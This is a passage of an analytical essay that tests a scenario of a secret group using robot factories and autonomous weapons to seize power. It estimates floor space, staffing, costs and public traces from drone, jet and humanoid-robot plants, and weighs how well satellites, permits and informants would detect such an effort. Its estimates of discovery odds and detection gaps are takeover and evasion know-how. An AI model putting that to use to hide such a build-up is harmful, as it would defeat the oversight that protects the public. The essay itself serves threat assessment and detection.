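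None of these accounts explains how Russia located the buildings. It could have used satellites, agents, intercepted calls or careless photographs. The company evidently worries about photographs. Army Recognition's *Ukraine’s Fire Point Produces 200 Strike Drones Daily* says it took Ukrainian journalists to one site blindfolded, and dev.ua reports that it did not let reporters photograph details of the building. Izvestia used customs declarations, which offer another way to find the buildings, since a list of suppliers can lead to the places they deliver to.

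Fire Point had scattered its assembly lines long before the strikes that, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's article, forced it to do so and almost ended its existence as a single company. It already had more than 50 sites in March and 83 in July. Russia's own count of 15,800 Ukrainian drones shot down the following month also shows no sign of a collapse in the supply of long-range drones.

The Associated Press found that many Ukrainian arms makers work underground or among civilian buildings, and that inaccurate Russian strikes, probably aimed at weapons plants, have killed many Ukrainians.

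### Why a private army would be easier to catch

Fire Point is hiding from an enemy with the help of its own state, which orders its weapons, protects arms factories with air defences and has simplified the paperwork for weapons production. It has had much more trouble in Denmark, where it is building a missile-fuel plant openly. The first building failed to meet safety requirements, which delayed the plant until late 2027 and raised its estimated cost above €150 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Flamingo missile maker’s new Danish plant delayed to 2027* (2026). A secret group might ignore such rules, but ordinary inspectors would then have a reason to shut it down even if nobody suspected it of making drones.

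Fire Point's workers also have strong reasons to keep its secrets, because the drones defend their country and a leak could get them killed. Workers on a plot against their own government would have reason to report it. If one in a thousand did, a workforce of 3,700 would produce three or four reports. The robots in Davidson's scenario would replace most of these workers, but landlords, suppliers and delivery drivers would remain as witnesses, and 50 sites would have more of them than one.

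The biggest difference between Fire Point and a private army is that police who found one of the army's workshops could arrest the people running it, seize their records and follow the deliveries to the rest. When Russia finds and destroys a Fire Point workshop, the others continue. Dispersal protects a network against bombing, but it also gives investigators more places to start.

Two confirmed losses among 50 sites in about two years would be a discovery rate of roughly 2 per cent per site per year. If the sites' chances were independent, the probability that all 50 stayed hidden would be about 36 per cent over one year (0.98^50) and 13 per cent over two. The 2 per cent is only a guess based on strikes, and smaller sites may be harder to find, but a state searching its own territory can use tax records, search warrants and informants that Russia does not have in Ukraine.

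Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau has already had such access, and recorded a conversation that, according to press accounts, mentioned three Fire Point weapons by model. The investigation also disrupted production and led to calls to nationalise the company, according to a Financial Times interview reported in Banker's *Украйна изстрелва сателити* (2026). A delay in approving €90 billion of European Union lending to Ukraine was another cause of the pause in large-scale production in 2026. By Terekh's account, missiles had not delayed a single contract.

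In one respect, though, Fire Point has had a harder time than a secret group would. Russia knows that the company exists, who runs it and roughly what it makes, and has a strong military reason to find its factories. At first, nobody would be looking for an unsuspected conspiracy.

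## Jet-powered combat aircraft: Anduril's Ohio factory

If the regular air force stayed loyal to its government, a private group that wanted to keep fighting would need its own combat aircraft, because long-range strike drones can hit a power station but can't fight an air force. Combat aircraft are much harder to build than a Geran-2. Anduril, a Californian arms company founded in 2017, has opened a factory for them in Ohio. The factory is also the closest thing so far to the start of Davidson's open route, because a private technology company is building autonomous weapons there openly and with the government's encouragement.

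The factory, Arsenal-1, is next to Rickenbacker International Airport, south of Columbus. Its first product is the FQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants as a wingman for crewed fighters. The Fury flies at just under the speed of sound and carries two air-to-air missiles, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory* (2026). Software can fly it, but Air Force officials say a human operator will make any decision to fire, as Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) reports.

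### Twenty-two stations

Each Fury moves through 22 workstations with roughly equal amounts of work. Workers assemble the structure at the first four. They then install the hydraulics, fuel lines and electronics, where most of the quality problems occur, followed by the landing gear, wings and engine. The last three stations are only for testing. With one eight-hour shift a day, an aircraft moves to the next station every five days, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Each aircraft therefore spends 110 working days on the line, which finishes one a week, or about 50 a year.

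Anduril says that three shifts would raise this to 150 a year. John Malone, who runs production of the Fury, also said that three shifts would cut the time at each station to a day and six hours, but at that pace the line would make 200 aircraft in 250 working days. It would make 150 if each station took five eight-hour shifts, which is a day and 16 hours of round-the-clock work.

These figures are all for capacity. By 27 July 2026 the factory had built one aircraft, which took about 90 working days from the start of production in March. The Air Force gave production contracts to both Anduril and General Atomics in June and plans to buy 100 to 150 aircraft in the first batch. If the two companies split that batch evenly, Anduril's share would provide work for one shift for only 12 to 18 months.

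About 30 workers trained by Anduril in California started the line. The company expected to have 250 people at the site by the end of 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026) put the number at 133 when the first aircraft was finished. If 250 people made 50 Furies a year, each aircraft would take five years of one person's work, about eight times as much as a Geran-2 at Alabuga. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 250 will be making other products.

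None of the work on the line is automated. "You're not going to see a bunch of robotics," Keith Flynn, Anduril's head of production, told reporters. Malone, who used to work at Tesla, thinks that trying to automate everything there nearly wrecked the launch of the Model 3. He expects to add robots later, for jobs such as painting and moving the aircraft between stations. Davidson's secret route depends on robots doing all the work, but Anduril, a rich company that specialises in autonomous machines, decided it could start a complicated line faster with people. Much better AI might reverse that judgement, but a group taking the secret route would have to get its robots working before it could build its first aircraft.

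### Floor and money per aircraft

Building 1, which houses the production line, has 775,000 square feet (72,000 square metres) of production space and another 120,000 square feet for offices and support, according to Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril’s Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead*. Other published figures for the building range from 365,000 square feet, in Aviation Week's *Anduril Opens Doors Of The Fury’s Future Home* (2026), to "about 1 million", which Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave in Axios' *Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"* (2026). The 775,000 figure is the best of these because the building's developer gives the same number.

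The investment in Building 1 is harder to estimate. Anduril has promised to spend at least $910.5 million by 2035, according to JobsOhio, the state's private development corporation, but that covers a whole campus of 5 million square feet, most of which had not been built in July 2026. Building 1 has about 15 per cent of the planned floor space, so its share would be roughly $141 million if the money were spread evenly across the campus.

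| What is divided | Total | Per aircraft at 50 a year | Per aircraft at 150 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production space in Building 1 | 72,000 m² | 1,440 m² | 480 m² |
| A quarter of that space | 18,000 m² | 360 m² | 120 m² |
| Investment in the whole campus | $910.5 million | $18.2 million | $6.1 million |
| Building 1's share of the investment, by floor area | $141 million | $2.8 million | $0.9 million |

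The figures for the whole building are upper bounds, provided the line reaches its capacity. Cushman reported for Janes, in *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production*, that in March 2026 the Fury line took up one side of the hall and left plenty of room for other products. Anduril planned to add a small jet-powered interceptor, a family of cruise missiles and a classified product to the building by the end of 2026. If the four lines shared the floor equally, each would have 18,000 square metres. The Fury would still have more than 800 square metres per station, about three tennis courts, so it probably needs even less.

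The plant's floor area doesn't include the factories that make the parts. Anduril buys the engine, a Williams turbofan that also powers business jets. It says that 94 per cent of the Fury's components are commercially available and that the parts list has about 5,000 different items. The designers chose aluminium over titanium for the airframe and avoided castings and forgings, which are hard to make. These choices simplify assembly, but they also move much of the factory space to other companies.

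Wages give a rough idea of how much of the work on a Fury is done in the Ohio building. The average salary at the finished campus should be about $132,000, so 250 people would cost $33 million a year, or $660,000 for each of 50 aircraft. The Air Force expected to pay $25 million to $30 million per aircraft. Wages in the building therefore account for only 2 or 3 per cent of the price, and the rest goes to suppliers, development, overheads and profit. A group that copied the building would reproduce only a small part of what it takes to make a Fury.

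Weapons need yet another site. Anduril makes solid rocket motors in Mississippi and intends to keep them there, because explosives have to stay away from the other work. Breaking Defense's *Anduril picks Columbus for new ‘Arsenal’ factory* (2025) reports Anduril saying that, for the same reason, it would probably not fit munitions to its aircraft in Ohio.

### Why a Fury needs so much more room than a Geran-2

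Alabuga used 3.6 square metres of assembly hall for each Geran-2 it made in a year. Building 1 would use 130 times as much per Fury on three shifts and 400 times as much on one. The three-shift figure is the fairer comparison because Alabuga also works around the clock. That figure falls to about 33 times if the Fury line needs only a quarter of the building.

Size explains some of the difference, but so does build time. With the factory running one shift, a Fury occupies floor space for 110 working days, while Fire Point says it builds an FP-1 in three days. Unlike a Geran-2, which only has to work once, the Fury has to land and fly again, so it needs landing gear, hydraulics and a much more durable engine, and every additional system brings more connections to check. Three of the 22 stations are only for testing, and Anduril was building a separate hangar at the airport for ground tests.

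A Fury costs about 360 to 430 times as much as a Geran-2, which Ukrainian intelligence prices at $70,000, but the floor area needed per aircraft, on three shifts, increases by a much smaller factor. For complicated machines, money and suppliers are likely to limit production before floor space does. A hundred Furies would cost $2.5 billion to $3 billion, more than a whole year's output of Geran-2s, but a single shift could build them in Building 1 in about two years.

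Electricity use would again be a weak clue, because it would be ordinary for a building of this size. At the earlier working figure of 200 kWh per square metre a year, Building 1 would use about 14 million kWh a year, as much as 1,350 American homes.

### What the 557 days leave out

Ohio announced the project on 16 January 2025, and the first aircraft left the line 557 days later, on 27 July 2026. JobsOhio's *First Ohio-Built Fury Rolls Off Anduril's Arsenal-1 Production Line* (2026) contrasts this with the three to five years that new aircraft factories usually need. JobsOhio's job is to attract companies to the state, so it has an incentive to make a flattering comparison.

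Anduril planned from the beginning to take over an existing structure, which the developer was due to complete in 2025, and the county had spent two decades preparing land for a large employer. In 2023 Anduril had bought the company that designed the original Fury, and it was already making a few of the aircraft at its Californian headquarters, according to FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory*. The 557 days therefore cover fitting out a building, training a workforce and finishing one aircraft of a known design. Even then, the main hangar was incomplete and the second building was still a shell when the first Fury came out, as WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) reported.

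Alabuga took about ten months to go from its deal with Iran to regular production in existing buildings. Anduril took 14 months from the announcement of its Ohio factory just to start production. Neither case suggests that a group could go from a decision to a fleet of complex aircraft in a few months, unless it already had the design, the hall and the trained staff.

### The public record before the first aircraft

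Anduril left a long public record, much of it because it sought funding from Ohio. The state approved a 30-year tax credit worth an estimated $452 million (Ohio Governor's office, *Governor DeWine Announces New Projects*, 2025). It also set aside $70 million for utilities, roads and a public airport taxiway (Ohio Governor's office, *Governor DeWine Announces Five New All Ohio Future Fund Sites*, 2025). JobsOhio added a $310 million grant (WYSU, 2025). These total $832 million, almost as much as Anduril promised to invest, although the tax credit runs until 2055 and depends on Anduril creating the jobs.

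Anduril had earlier presented its factory plan along with a $1.5 billion funding round, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Unveils 'Hyperscale' Arsenal-1 Factory Plan*. The governor's announcement, *Ohio Partners with Anduril to “Rebuild the Arsenal”*, gave the site and the production date, and the Associated Press reported the news nationally in *Palmer Luckey’s defense company, which thrived during Trump’s first term* (2025). Two months later, the developer, CT Realty, published the size of the buildings in *CT To Develop 5M SF For Anduril To Manufacture Defense Tech* (2025).

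| Date | Public trace | Months before the first aircraft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | Anduril presents its plan for a factory of 5 million square feet | 24 | Aviation Week |
| 16 January 2025 | The governor names the site, the runway access, 4,000 jobs and the July 2026 start | 18 | Ohio Governor's office |
| 27 January 2025 | The state approves the tax credit | 18 | Ohio Governor's office |
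| 13 February 2025 | The state announces money for utilities, roads and the taxiway | 17 | Ohio Governor's office |
| 14 March 2025 | The developer publishes the floor area of the first two factory buildings | 16 | CT Realty |
| 9 July 2025 | The press reports the $310 million grant | 13 | WYSU |
| Summer 2025 | The launch team starts training in California | about 12 | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Summer 2025 | Construction of Building 2 begins | about 12 | Defense Daily |
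| December 2025 | Reporters tour Building 1 and see walls going up on two more buildings | 7 | Aviation Week |
| 19 March 2026 | Reporters see the 22 stations | 4 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

Permits also belong on the list. The Associated Press reported that construction could begin only after state and local approvals, so officials must have approved Building 2 by the summer of 2025. Anduril's 2025 application to the county for tax incentives estimated 301 staff at the end of 2026.

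A secret group would leave far fewer traces than Anduril's factory, because it would not seek subsidies or publicity. But it would still need a production hall, several hundred workers or robots to replace them, and somewhere to fly the aircraft, and any new construction would leave planning files. Anduril (2025) advertised direct access to two 12,000-foot runways and a private 75-acre apron, about four times the area of Building 1's production floor. Test flights by an unfamiliar jet would be hard to explain at any airport with a control tower.

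The same traces are no warning when a company works in the open. Weapons makers used to wait for a production contract before they built a factory, but the Pentagon now presses them to invest first and take the risk that no order follows. Luckey said he did not want to wait for the government to "give me an order, give me money, then start building." A private company can therefore own a large weapons plant with no customer for its output, and American officials will see that as a service to the country.

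Visitors on the March 2026 tour could not see everything in Building 1. Construction for a separate weapons programme was under way behind a wall, and Anduril said that one of the products due there by the end of the year was classified. The Fury line has no overhead cranes, and its power and other utilities hang from above. This makes the equipment easy to move, so managers can use the space for another product. The same flexibility would be just as useful to an owner who wanted to switch a legal plant to his own purposes.

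## Ground robots: humanoid, four-legged and tracked machines

Aircraft can watch a street or destroy a building, but they can't search rooms, guard a door or make an arrest. A group that wanted to hold a country without soldiers would need machines on the ground, about 100,000 for a state of 5 million people if each machine replaced one soldier or police officer. Factories already make humanoid robots and four-legged "robot dogs" in the tens of thousands, and both armies in Ukraine use tracked and wheeled robots. Hardly any of the humanoids or dogs carry weapons, so counting them shows how fast industry can build such machines, but little about what they could do in a fight.

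### Shipments in 2026

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Chinese firms shipped 14,400 in all of 2025, roughly 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies a world total of about 18,000 for 2025, less than half the number shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

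| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 (share of 16,000) |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | – | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 5,511 | 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 1,079 (full-size only) | 3,200 |
| Booster Robotics | – | 850 |
| Galbot | – | 800 |
| All others together | – | 2,400 |
| World | about 18,000 | more than 16,000 |

All five leaders are Chinese. Galbot came fifth with about 800 robots, so the American companies Tesla and Figure and the Norwegian-American 1X must each have shipped fewer than that. Counterpoint may miss robots that a maker keeps for its own factories, however. Figure said in 2025 that its first production line was designed for up to 12,000 robots a year, and Tesla has announced a line for a million a year.

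AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had built 20,000 in total by September. Its third-quarter output was therefore slightly below its average for the previous two quarters, while the rest of the industry grew quickly. Some of the robots counted as humanoids, such as Galbot's, roll on a wheeled base and cannot use stairs.

Unitree's accounts suggest that many of the others are small. In 2025 its humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan (about $25,000). At that price, 4,200 robots would have brought in almost 700 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, but the company's entire revenue, including robot dogs, was 665 million, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. Either Counterpoint's estimate is too high, Unitree shipped some robots before it could book the sales, or the average price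 has dropped a lot. A drop is likely, because Unitree now sells a small humanoid, the R1 Air, from 29,900 yuan ($4,500).

Most buyers want the robots for show, service or research. AgiBot expects about 1,000 of its robots to be greeting and guiding visitors at one Chinese theme park chain by the end of 2026. Unitree sells largely to universities and laboratories, and Galbot's robots work in pharmacies. Factories and warehouses are still mostly running trials. These jobs are indoors, on flat floors, and among people who welcome the robots.

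Robot dogs are cheaper and more numerous. Unitree built 26,032 of them in 2025, up from 7,240 the year before, and sold them for an average of 30,300 yuan, or $4,500. Foreign customers provided almost 44 per cent of the company's main revenue that year, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). A group outside China could therefore buy such machines instead of making them, at least in small numbers.

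### What it takes to build them

Unitree had to describe its business in unusual detail when it listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026, and its prospectus is the best public record of what a robot factory needs.

Unitree owned no land or buildings at the end of 2025. It rented about 36,700 square metres in two groups of buildings in Hangzhou for production, research and offices, and its machinery had cost 13.1 million yuan, or $2 million. It made 5,716 humanoids there in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024, as well as its robot dogs. It has no fixed capacity, because it moves workers between lines as orders change. Although it makes its own motors and joints, it depends on ordinary workshops elsewhere for jobs such as machining, moulding plastic and winding motors.

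Dividing the rented space by all 31,748 robots made in the year gives 1.2 square metres each. A humanoid must take more space to make than a four-legged robot, so it is fairer to divide the space by sales revenue, 55 per cent of which came from humanoids.

| Plant | Floor, m² | Robots a year | m² per robot of yearly output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, all robots, 2025 | 36,700 | 31,748 | 1.2 | achieved |
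| Unitree, humanoids only | 20,400 (by revenue) | 5,716 | 3.6 | achieved, floor estimated |
| Unitree, dogs only | 16,400 (by revenue) | 26,032 | 0.6 | achieved, floor estimated |
| Agility Robotics, Oregon | 6,500 | 10,000 | 0.65 | planned |

The Unitree ratios probably overstate the space needed for production alone, because they include laboratory and office space and the company rented much of the total only from spring 2025. Agility, an American firm that makes a warehouse humanoid, gave its figures when it announced its plant in 2023, and they describe a factory at full capacity, which Agility has not yet reached. The ratios of the two humanoid makers differ more than fivefold, about the same as the gap between capacity and actual output at the drone plants.

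At Unitree's ratio of floor area to annual output, making 100,000 humanoids in one year would take around 360,000 square metres, three times the area of Alabuga's four assembly halls. Making them over three years would take 120,000 square metres, almost exactly the area of those halls. The same number of four-legged robots would need only 63,000 square metres, even if they were all made in one year.

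Unitree used 3.7 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as much as 350 American homes. That is 102 kWh per square metre of floor space, about half the 200 assumed for the other plants. The true rate was somewhat higher because the company did not occupy all the space all year, but 200 still looks generous for this kind of assembly.

Wages and salaries came to 158.5 million yuan ($24 million), or about $750 per robot. If the average employee cost between 100,000 and 300,000 yuan, which is a guess, Unitree had roughly 500 to 1,600 people, and a plant making 100,000 robots a year with the same output per worker would need 1,600 to 5,000. Niko Ciminelli, an adviser to the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *The Robots Are Here*, a June 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, that workers still assemble the great majority of Chinese robots by hand. So the firms that sell robot workers mostly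 don't use them to build robots. Davidson's secret route, in which machines do all the factory work, would require more automation than these companies have achieved.

Materials cost Unitree far more than labour. It spent 794 million yuan on them in 2025, half of it on mechanical parts. The motors and gears that move the joints make up 50 to 70 per cent of the cost of a finished robot's parts. Most of that supply chain is in China, which affects whether others would notice the orders more than it affects the size of the plant.

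A hundred thousand humanoids at Unitree's average 2025 price would cost $2.5 billion, about as much as a year of Geran-2 production at Alabuga. Unitree's production costs were only 40 per cent of its revenue, so a group that could match those costs would pay around $1 billion for the humanoids. The robot dogs would cost $450 million at the selling price. These figures exclude weapons.

### Armed vehicles in Ukraine

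The military robots in use today have wheels, tracks or four legs because such machines are simple, cheap and expendable, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply its army with 15,000 ground robots in 2025. Most carry ammunition and food to the front or bring back the wounded, work that kills many drivers. Others carry machine guns or explosives.

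A few units say robots have taken or held ground for them. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only flying drones and ground robots, and that the surviving defenders surrendered to the machines. A robot company in the same brigade later said it had kept one tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun at a front-line position for 45 days, rearming and maintaining it about every two days. Both accounts come from the brigade itself, which has a reputation to protect and a recruiting campaign to promote.

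If they are accurate, they matter because a machine held one position for six weeks, and an autonomous force would have to hold positions everywhere. But these weapons were remote-controlled, with operators choosing the targets from a safe distance. Mechanics also had to be close enough to service the vehicle every other day. The job was easier than policing, because anyone who approached a trench in that sector was almost certainly an enemy, while most people passing a machine gun at a crossroads in a capital would be civilians.

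Russia is expanding its fleet of ground vehicles and is deploying the Kurier, a robotic mortar that loads and fires without human input. Automatic loading is much simpler than deciding whom to shoot, so the Kurier is weak evidence of the kind of autonomy that matters for a coup.

Far fewer of these vehicles are made than flying drones. ARX Robotics, a German company, is building up to 1,800 a year at a new plant in Britain. Even Ukraine, which is at war, made only 15,000, less than one per cent of the millions of FPV drones it made in the same year.

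### Rifles on robots

China's army has taken robot dogs armed with rifles to joint exercises since 2023, including one with Cambodia in 2024, according to Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI*. A Chinese soldier described them as replacements for people in urban reconnaissance and assault. Chinese military writers also want humanoid robots, partly because an invasion of Taiwan could mean fighting from block to block. Researchers at the China Association for Science and Technology concede that a single humanoid would have very limited effect in an attack, but they see more promise in large groups.

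For an internal security force, the more relevant Chinese examples are unarmed. In the city of Mianyang, humanoids help direct traffic from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. In Hangzhou and Wenzhou, a ball-shaped robot that can carry a net gun and run for ten hours accompanies police on patrol. China has more robots and more police than any other country, and a government willing to watch its citizens, but it hasn't published a case of a robot patrol that works without people.

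Foundation, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, makes a humanoid called Phantom that is 1.75 metres tall, carries 20 kilograms and costs about $150,000, six times as much as the average Unitree. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, wants Phantom to carry an M4 rifle and be the first through the door, and plans to build 50,000 by the end of 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*. The US armed forces have given the company $24 million in research contracts, some of it for work on breaching enemy positions.

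Two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February 2026 for trials in carrying supplies and reconnaissance. They did not fight, and no humanoid had fired a weapon in a war when The Next Web reported on the trials. The company says a human operator will keep the final decision on lethal force, but it also wants to rely less on remote control over time.

Foundation's production target deserves little weight. The company planned to build 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027, a 250-fold increase in the first year and 1,250-fold over two. Building 10,000 in 2026 would have meant an average of 2,500 a quarter, but all the companies outside Counterpoint's top five together shipped about 2,400 in the third quarter. Foundation had raised roughly $21 million by spring, enough to pay for 140 Phantoms at the list price, and was seeking $500 million more. Its credibility is also poor.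 Its early fundraising material claimed an investment and a $300 million order from General Motors, which denied both, and a co-founder said he was embarrassed by the documents.

A robot army might have some effect before it exists, though. Videos of a Chinese humanoid army spread widely online until the broadcaster France 24 showed that they were AI-generated. A few hundred real robots and plenty of fake footage could frighten a garrison for a day or two, but they couldn't run a country afterwards.

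### What limits them as an occupying force

Heat and batteries are the first limits on humanoid robots. A year or two ago, when researchers had Unitree's G1 carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms, it overheated after five minutes and needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. By June 2026 it could work for five to ten minutes and rest for ten to fifteen, Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis told Schneider. That still allows only 8 to 12 hours of work a day, before subtracting time for charging.

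The earlier estimate of 30,000 ground robots for 25,000 guarded places assumed that each could work 20 hours a day. Guarding the same places would take 50,000 robots if each worked 12 hours a day, and 75,000 if each worked 8. Standing guard is lighter work than carrying boxes, although a humanoid has to use its leg motors even to stand still. Wheeled and tracked vehicles can park without using their motors, which is one reason armies prefer them, but they can't climb many of the stairs that a force holding buildings would encounter.

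Performance on rough ground is harder to judge because the machines are changing quickly. In April 2025 fewer than 30 per cent of the humanoids entered in a Beijing half-marathon finished, and those that did needed several battery changes and, in some cases, human help. In February 2026, 25 Unitree robots vaulted tables, turned somersaults and changed formation at up to four metres a second on Chinese national television, but engineers had planned every step for a stage they knew. Unitree itself lists endurance, safety and reliable operation in unstructured surroundings among the obstacles to wide use, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are Chinas humanoid robot makers racing*.

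The robots would also need repairs. Unitree says its padding and shock absorbers cut joint and electronics failures from falls and kicks by at least 30 per cent, but it doesn't give the underlying failure rate, and nobody has published one for a humanoid that works outdoors every day. The second version of Foundation's Phantom has waterproofing and simpler electronics to prevent short circuits, which hints at what went wrong with the first. An occupying force would also have to expect sabotage. In June 2025 demonstrators in Los Angeles used the Waymo app to summon driverless taxis and set them on fire. People under occupation would have much stronger reasons to burn a robot.

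The most serious limit is the machines' need for human control. Ukraine's armed vehicles have operators, and Phantom switches between its own software and supervised remote control. Operators work in shifts as soldiers do, so covering the 25,000 places with one operator per machine on duty would take 100,000 people, as many as the soldiers the machines were supposed to replace. If each operator could supervise ten machines, 10,000 would be enough, but that is still far more people than a small conspiracy could trust.

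Remote control also depends on a radio link, which buildings and hills weaken on the ground even when nobody is jamming it. The fibre-optic cable that protects some FPVs from jamming is less practical in a city, where a passing car or a person with scissors can cut it. Onboard software would remove the need for either link, but it would have to cope with crowds, children, plain-clothes police and people who surrender. According to Knuhtsen, robots like the G1 are now learning a simpler task, picking up a box and putting it somewhere else.

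As with FPVs, better AI would help most here. Ciminelli expects robots to do coarse handling jobs widely within two to four years, even at the current pace. But he calls it "enormously naive" to believe that AI can get around a missing supply chain. Cooling, batteries and joints improve through building and testing hardware, which Unitree does quickly because its suppliers are nearby. A secret factory would have trouble copying that arrangement.

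### The distance to 100,000

| Source of machines | Yearly output | Years to make 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All humanoid makers, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | 64,000 | 1.6 |
| Unitree's robot dogs, 2025 | 26,000 | 3.8 |
| Unitree's humanoids, at the same third-quarter rate | 17,000 | 6 |
| Ukraine's ground vehicles, planned for 2025 | 15,000 | 6.7 |
| ARX Robotics' British plant, planned | 1,800 | 56 |
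| Foundation's Phantom, planned for 2025 | 40 | 2,500 |

At their present output, the world's humanoid makers together would need about 19 months to build the force, if they sold nothing to anyone else. If the robots wore out after a year, keeping the force at strength would take more than one and a half times that output. The 6.8 million machines estimated for the United States would take over a century to build at the present rate.

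Those times could shrink fast. In October 2026 JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, which it expects to be 21 per cent of the world market, according to udn's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. That implies a market of about 530,000, so 100,000 robots would be less than a fifth of that year's production. The forecast is a weak guide, because the bank raised it partly on the word of Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, who sells robots and whose company's shares had recently risen 65 per cent in two weeks after a steep fall. Wang now expects a breakthrough in physical AI within one to three years, where he used to allow up to ten. But the growth from 18,000 humanoids in 2025 to 38,000 in nine months of 2026 has already happened, and it supports Cotra's view that production of robot bodies can grow quickly. The robots go to theme parks and trial projects,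 which supports Lee's doubts about how soon they will do useful work.

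## What satellites can detect

Satellites can photograph both a drone workshop of 1,000 square metres and a humanoid robot plant of 360,000. But an observer with no prior suspicions also has to find the right building among all the others in the country and work out what people make there. Both tasks are much harder, and there is less public evidence about them.

### Seeing a building

The best public record of satellite search comes from SMART, a programme that began around 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It paid companies to write software that finds construction sites in satellite images. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, by Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, describes the images the programme used. The table also shows how many pixels the 1,000-square-metre drone workshop and one of Alabuga's original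 halls would each fill.

| Satellite | Width of a pixel | Usual gap between images of one place | Pixels on the workshop | Pixels on the Alabuga hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m | 15 days | 1 | 42 |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 to 10 days | 10 | 380 |
| Planet | 3 to 5 m | 1 day | 40 to 110 | 1,500 to 4,200 |
| WorldView-3 | 0.3 m | 1 to 6 months | 11,000 | 420,000 |

The sharpest satellite images used to be the rarest, but newer fleets have narrowed that gap. McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025), in *Smartflow*, say that their company, BlackSky, can photograph a place up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, though this is useful only for places that somebody has already chosen to watch. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. ICEYE has 54 radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimetres, according to Seed Daily. Its widest images cover up to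 60,000 square kilometres, so about 150 of them would cover the land area of the United States, but they are much coarser than 25 centimetres.

Heat images can sometimes show which buildings are busy. At the 200 kWh per square metre a year assumed earlier, light assembly gives off about 23 watts per square metre on average, which is hard to pick out by day because the midday sun can deliver around 1,000. Each of Landsat 8's heat pixels also covers about 10,000 square metres, ten times the area of the workshop. Large plants in cold countries are easier to detect, as Alabuga's snow-free roofs showed, although a heated warehouse would also melt the snow on its roof.

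The detection thresholds of classified satellites are not public. Governments that own these satellites can probably detect more than these figures suggest, but a sharper image of a roof would still not show what is inside the building.

### Finding a site nobody has named

Analysts can't look at every image of a whole country, so any search has to start with software. IARPA wanted its SMART program to lead to "global alerting for changes of interest" and chose heavy construction as the first test. Given only a region and a range of dates, the software had to fetch its own images, find every construction site and identify when work started and ended.

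SMART counted only sites with more than 8,000 square metres of disturbed ground, including yards and car parks, so a smaller building could still qualify. Fire Point's sites average only 4,000 square metres of floor space, and one built from scratch might fall on either side of that threshold. SMART also counted supermarkets, hospitals, schools, churches and blocks of flats along with factories, so a system could get a perfect score without identifying which sites were factories.

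*WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) tested a system built mainly by the software company Kitware on 17 SMART regions, using only free images from Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2. The system's average F1 score was 43 per cent. F1 combines the share of real sites that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the system would have found 43 per cent of the sites, and 57 per cent of its alarms would have been wrong.

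Scores for individual regions ranged from 0 to 71 per cent. False alarms covered an average of 2.5 per cent of the ground searched. In a 400-square-kilometre region, the size of the one SMART used near Dubai, that would be 10 square kilometres, or a hundred times the area of a 100,000-square-metre plant.

*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores for later versions improved over 18 months of retraining, including in regions the developers had not seen. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports that the team beat its targets for the programme's second phase, but gives no figures. BlackSky also calls its system effective, and says it may publish measurements once IARPA releases the underlying data. Both companies sell this kind of work,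 so their claims deserve some scepticism, but the published 43 per cent probably understates what the best systems can now do.

Academic tests have produced higher scores on other tasks. *OPTIMUS* (2025) reports F1 scores of 73 to 76 per cent for software that distinguishes lasting changes from seasonal ones. But a lasting change could be a reservoir or a new housing estate, so these scores don't show that software can pick out factories.

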